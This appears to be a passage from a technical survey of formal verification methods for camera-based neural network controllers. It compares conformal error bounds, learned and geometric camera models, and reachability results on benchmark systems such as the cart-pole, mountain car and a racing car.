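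*Bridging Dimensions* makes a stronger claim in Theorem 1, that with a probability of at least 95% the enlarged sets contain the whole reachable tube, which means every run from every start in the region. To prove this, the paper argues in its appendix that if the difference between two runs stays within the bound with a certain confidence, the set of all runs does so with the same confidence, but this doesn't follow.

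Suppose the two controllers disagree badly on 1% of the region, perhaps because glare hides the pole there, and hardly at all elsewhere. The 58th smallest of 60 scores is large only if at least three random starts fall into that 1%, which has about a 2% chance of happening. Otherwise β is small, and the enlarged sets miss the runs that start in that 1% unless the sets have enough surplus to include them. The chance that the sets contain the whole tube may therefore be only about 2%. The guarantee for a single random start still holds, because 99% of starts lie in the rest of the region.

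The proofs for several regions contain another gap. The enlarged sets have to cover every part of the starting region, but the proof of Theorem 4 takes the union of the events in which they cover each part, and this union occurs even if they cover only one. If the sets covered each of 64 parts independently with a probability of 95%, they would cover all 64 with a probability of about 4%.

This gap does not matter for a start drawn at random from the whole region, because the start lies in only one part, and an average of probabilities that are all at least 95% is itself at least 95%. The gap does matter when an engineer relies only on the parts that passed verification, because a part is more likely to pass if its bound is too low by chance.

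The 95% is an average over all the samples the engineer might have drawn. In about 42% of samples of 60 runs, the 58th smallest score covers less than 95% of starts, and in about 5% it covers less than 90%. Among 64 parts, about three would have a bound that covers less than 90% of starts.

An engineer could get a stronger statement by using the largest of the 60 scores, which has only a 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, chance of covering less than 95% of starts. To cover at least 95% of starts in all 64 parts at once with 95% confidence, each part would need 140 runs, or 8,960 in total. The engineer could then select the parts that pass without losing that confidence.

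### Statistical and exhaustive guarantees

The result combines an exhaustive proof with a statistical estimate. POLAR's calculation covers every run of the student. The bound on the disagreement can fail on some runs, and these may all be crashes. Lowering the error rate to 0.1% would take at least 999 runs per region.

The guarantee also depends on where the system starts in practice. If the engineer samples starting states uniformly but the real pendulum always starts in one corner that makes up 5% of the region, every real run could be an exception.

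Geng and colleagues argue that their method relies less on statistics than pure sampling does, because it samples only the part that is hardest to model. They compare it with a baseline that uses conformal prediction alone. Such a method can score each simulated run by how far it ends outside the target. If the run with the 58th smallest of 60 scores reached the target, a new random run will reach it with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee requires no reachable sets, so the sets do not improve the probability for one random start. Their advantage is reducing the remaining uncertainty to a single quantity, the disagreement between two controllers, which engineers can lower by training or check with extra sensors.

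For controllers that take the state as input, an optimizer can sometimes find the worst disagreement exactly. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) considers a network that approximates a conventional controller. If the network's worst-case error is below a certain constant, the system remains stable in the sense that bounded errors cause only bounded deviations. A related theorem, which shows that the system also settles at its target, requires the error to have a small Lipschitz constant. A bound of this kind would justify a claim about the whole reachable tube, but finding one for an image-based controller would again require a search over images.

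### Avoiding the need for a bound

Some methods approximate perception to move verification from images into the state space. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) points out that these methods apply only after training, so they cannot help a controller learn to be safer. Two other approaches use simple controllers during training.

*Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning by Reachability Analysis over Learned Models* distils a neural controller into a linear one whose coefficients change over time. For the cart-pole, each time step has its own four coefficients and a constant. A polynomial could imitate the network more closely, but Wang and Zhu chose linear functions to balance expressiveness and verifiability. They verify the linear controller, and during operation the neural controller may act as long as the next state stays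 within the verified region. If the neural controller's action might lead outside that region, a program replaces it with one from the linear controller.

The two controllers can therefore disagree without invalidating the proof. But the program needs the current state as input and a dynamics model to predict the next one. Wang and Zhu learn this model from data as a formula with an error interval, so their guarantee depends on how well the formula fits the real system.

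Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, object that distillation does not establish that a student is equivalent to the original network. They instead train a controller that is verifiable from the start. It divides the state space into cells, and a network chooses the coefficients of one linear function for each cell. An engineer can read out these functions exactly after training, so no student is needed. Verification was up to 438 times as fast as for ordinary networks, and one test system had 12 state variables. But these controllers also take the state as input, so the method does not verify a controller that steers by camera.

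### A small learned camera instead of a small controller

Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, keep the image-based controller and replace the camera with a network that turns a state into a 96 × 96 pixel image without using random inputs. Earlier researchers had used generative networks that also take random inputs, called latent variables, and can produce several images for one state. These inputs have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of values a proof should cover.

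In a comparison on four systems, a generative network with two latent variables produced less accurate images than a model without them, and led to reachable sets with 2 to 637 times the area. The latent variables let the network generate images that the camera does not produce, which made verification harder without covering more of the real system's behaviour.

Training the learned camera involves a trade-off between accurate pixels and accurate controller actions. The training loss is the pixel error plus λ times the squared difference between the controller's actions on real and generated images. For the mountain car with λ = 0, runs with the learned camera differed from real ones by an average of 3.07% of the range of states. With λ = 0.1, the difference fell to 0.11%, while the pixel error rose by less than a fifth. With λ = 100, the network fits one particular controller more than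 it fits the camera. Its pixel error was about six times as large as with λ = 0, and the controller's actions were only slightly more accurate than with λ = 0.1.

In these loops, the learned camera and the controller together caused an average of 67% to 78% of the surplus in the reachable sets. Their share rose from 36% to 62% for boxes spanning 1% of each starting range to 83% to 96% for boxes spanning 10%. In CLIPPER's tests, where the controllers receive the state directly, the equations of motion mattered more.

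The researchers therefore use the controller's actions to choose where to split a box. For each state variable, they cut the box in half, simulate one run from the centre of each half, and add up the differences between the actions along the two runs. They then split the variable with the largest sum. On the cart-pole, this rule often splits the range of the cart's speed. The speed is not visible in a single image and hardly affects the limit on the pole's angle, but it changes the cart's position in later images. After 800 seconds, 8% of the starting region was still undecided with this rule, compared with 18% when the method always split the widest range. For a braking car with four uncertain quantities, 56% remained undecided even with the new rule.

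The 2025 paper's conformal guarantee covers one random run, not the whole reachable tube. A later version, *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, says its proofs apply only to the loop with the learned camera and leaves a statistical bound on the difference from the real system to future work.

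## Cameras represented by error bounds that depend on the state

A learned camera gives the tool thousands of pixels to enclose at every step. If the controller first reduces each image to one or two numbers, an engineer can leave out the pixels and model only the errors in those numbers. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, verify systems of this kind. A perception network turns an image into an estimate, such as the car's position, and a separate controller acts on the estimate. In the verified model, a single equation replaces the camera and the perception network:

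estimate = *g*(*x*) + *v*

Here *x* is the state, *g*(*x*) is the correct value and *v* is the error. The tool requires only a bound on the size of *v*, which the researchers compute from recorded runs using conformal prediction. The same group published a fuller study in December 2025, with a racing car as a second test system and a way to merge branches.

The method does not suit a network that turns images directly into actions, because such a network produces no estimate whose error an engineer could measure.

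### Why one bound for all states is loose

A single error bound for the whole state space has to cover the states where the network's estimates are worst. If errors reach 0.5 on one part of a track and 0.1 on the rest, the tool has to allow for errors of 0.5 everywhere on the track.

An earlier method, from *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023), lets the bound change over time. It gives each time step its own weight and scores a run by its largest weighted error, so the bound can be narrow at steps where errors are usually small. It uses one set of runs to choose the weights and another to compute the bound.

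A time-based bound works well if all runs reach the difficult places at about the same time. But a racing car that starts a metre further back reaches the corner about four control steps later. The bound therefore has to be wide at every step when some car might be in the corner, even for cars still on the straight. To avoid this, Waite and colleagues make the bound depend on the state.

### One bound for each region

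The method divides the state space into regions. For each region, it takes the largest error from each run while the run was in that region, and uses conformal prediction to turn these errors into a bound. Each region *i* has a permitted failure rate αᵢ, and these rates add up to the overall rate α. The probability that an error exceeds its bound in any region is at most the sum of the regional probabilities, and therefore at most α.

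The tool then computes reachable sets in the usual way, with the error limited by the bound for the state's current region. A run can leave these sets only if one of its errors exceeds its bound. With α = 5%, a new random run therefore has a probability of at least 95% of staying inside the sets throughout. This guarantee again applies to one random run, not to every run from the starting region.

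Smaller regions can fit the errors more closely, but each region gets a smaller share of the permitted failures. Suppose each of 1,500 runs passes through every region. With one region and α = 5%, the bound is the 75th largest score. With seven regions and equal shares, each region's bound may fail on only 0.7% of runs, so it is the 10th largest score. At that share, a region with fewer than 139 runs has an infinite bound.

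The first version of the method gives all regions equal shares. The version in the fuller study can also give a larger share to a region where that lowers the bound a lot. For example, ignoring a few more of the largest scores lowers the bound a lot in a region where they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but hardly at all in one where they are 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10.

### Choosing the borders

The best division is the one that gives the smallest reachable sets, but computing these sets takes many hours per division. The researchers instead minimize a quantity that they expect to go along with small sets. It is the sum, over all recorded states, of

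γ*ᵗ* · *wᵢ* · η*ᵢ*

where *t* is the time step, *wᵢ* is the number of recorded states in the region and η*ᵢ* is the region's error bound. The factor *wᵢ* gives priority to the regions that the system visits most. Because the sum also runs over every state, a region with twice as many states counts four times as much. With γ = 0.9, a state at step 22 counts about a tenth as much as one at the start. Early errors deserve more weight because they have longer to grow.

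The borders are cuts at fixed values of a state variable. Moving a cut shifts recorded states abruptly from one region to another, so gradient descent does not work, and the researchers use a genetic algorithm instead. It starts with 1,000 random divisions. In each of 100 rounds, it keeps the better half and replaces the rest with combinations and random variations of those it kept.

The final bounds come from a separate set of runs, so the search for good cuts does not bias them.

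The researchers merge each region that contains no recorded states with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. The over-approximated sets may enter such a region even though real runs hardly ever do, and the tool needs a bound there to continue. The 95% guarantee permits this because it covers only random real runs.

### A set that crosses a border

Suppose a car's position is between 0.8 and 1.2, and the estimate of it is accurate to within 0.1 below position 1 and to within 0.5 above it. The controller sets the velocity to minus the estimated position. The tool can split the set at position 1 and follow both branches, or merge the branches into one box after computing the velocities. The last row shows the result for a single bound of 0.5 at all positions.

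| Set | Position | Estimate | New velocity | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch below the border | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.7 to 1.1 | −1.1 to −0.7 | 0.08 |
| Branch above the border | 1.0 to 1.2 | 0.5 to 1.7 | −1.7 to −0.5 | 0.24 |
| Both branches merged | 0.8 to 1.2 | – | −1.7 to −0.5 | 0.48 |
| Single bound of 0.5 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.3 to 1.7 | −1.7 to −0.3 | 0.56 |

The two branches have a total area of 0.32, so merging them increases the area by half. The merged box includes states that neither branch allows, such as a car at position 0.9 with a velocity of −1.6.

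After a tenth of a second, the two branches cover positions from 0.69 to 1.15, while the merged box covers 0.63 to 1.15. If the car must stay above 0.65, the proof succeeds with the two branches but fails with the merged box. However, the number of branches can double at every step.

In the fuller study, the algorithm merges branches only when their number exceeds a set limit. It groups branches whose centres are close together. In Verisig each branch is a Taylor model, so the algorithm averages the polynomials in a group and widens the error interval until the result contains every member. Merging branches that nearly coincide loses little precision. The algorithm also deletes some branches that lie entirely inside another, since following them would add nothing.

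### Results for the mountain car

The first test system is again the mountain car with the network that Ivanov and colleagues verified. A second network estimates the car's position from greyscale images of 400 × 600 pixels. It learned from images with nine levels of contrast, but on the blurred images used to test it, its errors varied strongly with the car's position.

They recorded 4,000 runs of 90 steps, from starting positions between −0.55 and −0.45. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The table shows results for regions with equal shares and for the best of four versions of the time-based method. The total width is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all steps.

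| Error bounds | Total width | Largest width | Hours | Test runs within the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 | 95.1% |
| 3 regions | 6.07 | 0.203 | 100 | 95.3% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Time-based | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the state-based method produced a total width 21% smaller than the time-based method did, but verification took more than five times as long. The time-based bound creates no branches because it is the same for every state at a given step. With only two or three regions, the state-based sets were wider than the best time-based ones. Unequal shares changed the total width by less than 4%.

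The coverage percentages are too close to show a difference between the methods. With 2,000 test runs, each percentage varies by about half a point either way by chance alone.

Leaving out the pixels saves a lot of computation. Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) needed 11,000 to 35,700 processor hours for the same controller with learned images of 600 pixels. The images here have 240,000 pixels, but the longest proof took 283 hours because image size affects only the recording of the runs. But the new starting range is narrower, and the guarantee is a probability of 95% instead of a proof about every run of the model.

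The model also represents the error as noise that can change at every step, although blur may bias the estimate in the same direction for many steps.

### Results for the racing car

The racing car receives 21 laser rays in a simulated hallway. A network and a particle filter estimate how far the car is from its planned path and how much its heading differs from the path's direction. The controller adds the two estimates and steers fully to one side or the other, depending on the sign of the sum. Most of the error occurs near the corner. The state has four dimensions, but the researchers drew borders only along the two position coordinates.

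Here the state-based bounds made the reachable sets only slightly tighter. The best division, with nine regions, gave sets with a total area of 2.456 square metres over 50 steps, compared with 2.469 for the best time-based version. The sets stayed at least 20.95 centimetres from the walls, about 1 centimetre farther than with time-based bounds. Both methods took around 200 hours.

The state-based bounds contained the errors of 97.5% of test runs, above the 95% target, while the time-based bounds contained about 95%. Adding up the regional failure rates overstates the total if the same runs tend to fail in several regions, so a less cautious calculation might give smaller sets at the same 95%.

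Most of the branches came from the controller, not from the regions. Whenever the set of possible sums includes zero, the car may steer fully left or fully right, and the tool has to follow both. This made the system a good test of merging:

| Maximum number of branches | Total area (m²) | Closest distance to a wall (cm) | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 | 8.99 | 49 |
| 50 | 3.063 | 19.92 | 74 |
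| 100 | 2.614 | 20.95 | 109 |
| 300 | 2.456 | 20.95 | 213 |
| 500 | 2.446 | 20.95 | 336 |

Raising the branch limit from 100 to 500 tripled the computation time without changing the smallest distance to a wall. The car comes closest to a wall just after the corner, when there are still few branches, so later merging cannot affect that distance. A limit of 100 would be enough to prove that the car avoids the walls, but the extra branches might matter for proving that it ends up in a small target area.

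### A learned camera that gives one image per state

If a controller turns images directly into actions, the model has to include the pixels. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a deterministic world model, a learned model of the camera that takes two state variables, such as a cart's position and its pole's angle, and no random inputs. It represents the camera under the conditions of its training images. The researchers expect difficulties with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

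The first version of the work, from December 2025, trained the network on 10,000 pairs of states and images for each system. It divided a two-dimensional range of starting states into small cells and verified 20 steps from each with the tool StarV. A cell counts as successful if 100 simulated runs with the original camera all reach the goal. The table shows how many of these cells StarV verified, first for the loop with the learned camera and then with a conformal margin for the difference between the two cameras.

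| System | Cells | Hours on 64 cores | Verified with learned camera | Margin | Verified with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 3,600 | 2.3 | 85% | 0.093 | 13% |
| Mountain car | 6,400 | 1.5 | 96% | 0.022 | 94% |
| Pendulum | 5,000 | 3.5 | 93% | 0.049 | 65% |

(The paper is inconsistent about whether its percentages refer to successful or unsuccessful cells. Since a margin can only reduce the number of verified cells, they must refer to successful ones.)

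These times come to between one and three minutes on one core per cell. Adding the margin takes little computation but can make most of the proofs fail. Geng and colleagues attribute the drop for the cart-pole to that system's sensitivity to small errors. Their method of computing the margin probably contributes, because they add up the differences in all the state variables and apply the whole sum to each variable. The pole may lean by at most 12 degrees, or 0.209 radians, and a margin of 0.093 uses up 44% of that on each side. A separate margin for the angle could not be larger and would probably be smaller.

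In a later version with a faster verifier, the researchers also varied all four of the cart-pole's starting values. With simple interval bounds, the verifier checked more than 130,000 boxes in 800 seconds and proved nothing. With linear bounds, which track how the pixels depend on the state, and the same splitting method, it left 27% of the starting region undecided after about 14,500 checks. Splitting the starting region into smaller boxes therefore did not make up for loose bounds on the images.

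### Images assembled from moving parts

Engineers who know how a scene is drawn do not need to learn a model of the camera. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) divides an image into parts and describes how each part rotates or shifts as the state changes.

One of their systems is the Acrobot, which has two linked arms. The first arm rotates by an angle θ₁ about a fixed point. The second rotates by θ₂ about a joint at the end of the first arm, at (*r* cos θ₁, *r* sin θ₁), where *r* is the first arm's length in pixels. If *r* is 40 and θ₁ is uncertain by 5 degrees, the joint's position is uncertain by about 3.5 pixels. The Acrobot's state also includes two angular velocities, but the image depends only on the two angles, so two uncertain numbers determine all 30,000 colour values of a 100 × 100 image.

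Each part has a mask α, which is 1 where the part covers a pixel and 0 where it does not. For one part, the colour of a pixel is

(1 − α) · background + α · part

If a black arm (brightness 0) moves across a white background (brightness 1) and the mask at one pixel can lie between 0.2 and 0.8, the pixel's brightness also lies between 0.2 and 0.8. When there are several parts, the formula makes those in front cover those behind.

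DeepG, an existing method, bounds each pixel of each part between two linear functions of the rotation and shift. CROWN, another existing method, combines the parts and carries the bounds through the controller and the equations of motion. The resulting sets contain every state that the modelled system can reach. Unlike the learned camera, this model adds no error of its own as long as the real image consists of these parts and they move as described. But it leaves out shadows, reflections and new objects unless an engineer describes them. The experiments cover only rotations and shifts, although the framework also has parameters for brightness and contrast.

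For 100 × 100 images, bounding the pixels took 4.3 seconds for a pendulum, 17.3 for a cart-pole and 26.2 for the Acrobot. These times cover only the image, and the tool has to repeat the calculation at each step. Images with 100 times as many pixels took 7 to 36 times as long. The time also grows with the range of possible states, because DeepG has to search that range for violations of its bounds.

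The reachable sets stayed useful for several steps and then became loose, most quickly for the Acrobot with the largest images. Each image size had its own controller, so image size may not be the only reason. Estornell and colleagues consider the method suited to simulated training, where the state is known and the scene can be divided into parts. They say a real camera would require further guarantees.

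### Conditions missing from the data

A conformal bound applies to new runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones. The mountain car's network had learned from images without blur, but its error bounds came only from runs with blurred images, so they allowed for blur. If the researchers had recorded those runs with sharp images, the bounds would probably have been too small for a blurred camera. The tool would still have computed reachable sets, but nothing in them would have revealed the problem.

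Suppose an engineer records only daytime runs and obtains a 95% guarantee. If the car then makes 20% of its runs at night, and the errors at night always exceed their bounds, the guarantee covers only 0.8 · 0.95 = 76% of all runs. Some of the night runs may still be safe, but the reachable sets are not guaranteed to contain them. Dividing the state space more finely does not help, because the car can be at the same position and speed by day and by night.

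A new controller can invalidate the bounds even if the camera and the lighting stay the same, because it may take the system to states where the estimates are worse. Waite and colleagues therefore assume that the recorded runs come from the controller being verified and leave the use of other data to future work.

The deterministic world model has the same weakness. If its training images show only daylight, it generates a daylight image for every state, and the margin measured in daylight does not cover the difference at night. The geometric model needs no calibration data, but a shadow it does not describe puts the real image outside its bounds.

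*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a learned camera model whose inputs are the state and a latent variable *z*, which represents surrounding conditions such as lighting and weather. The tool must verify the loop over a range of *z* as well as a range of states, which adds at least one uncertain dimension. One proof can then cover both day and night, provided that the range of *z* includes values that reproduce the images of each.
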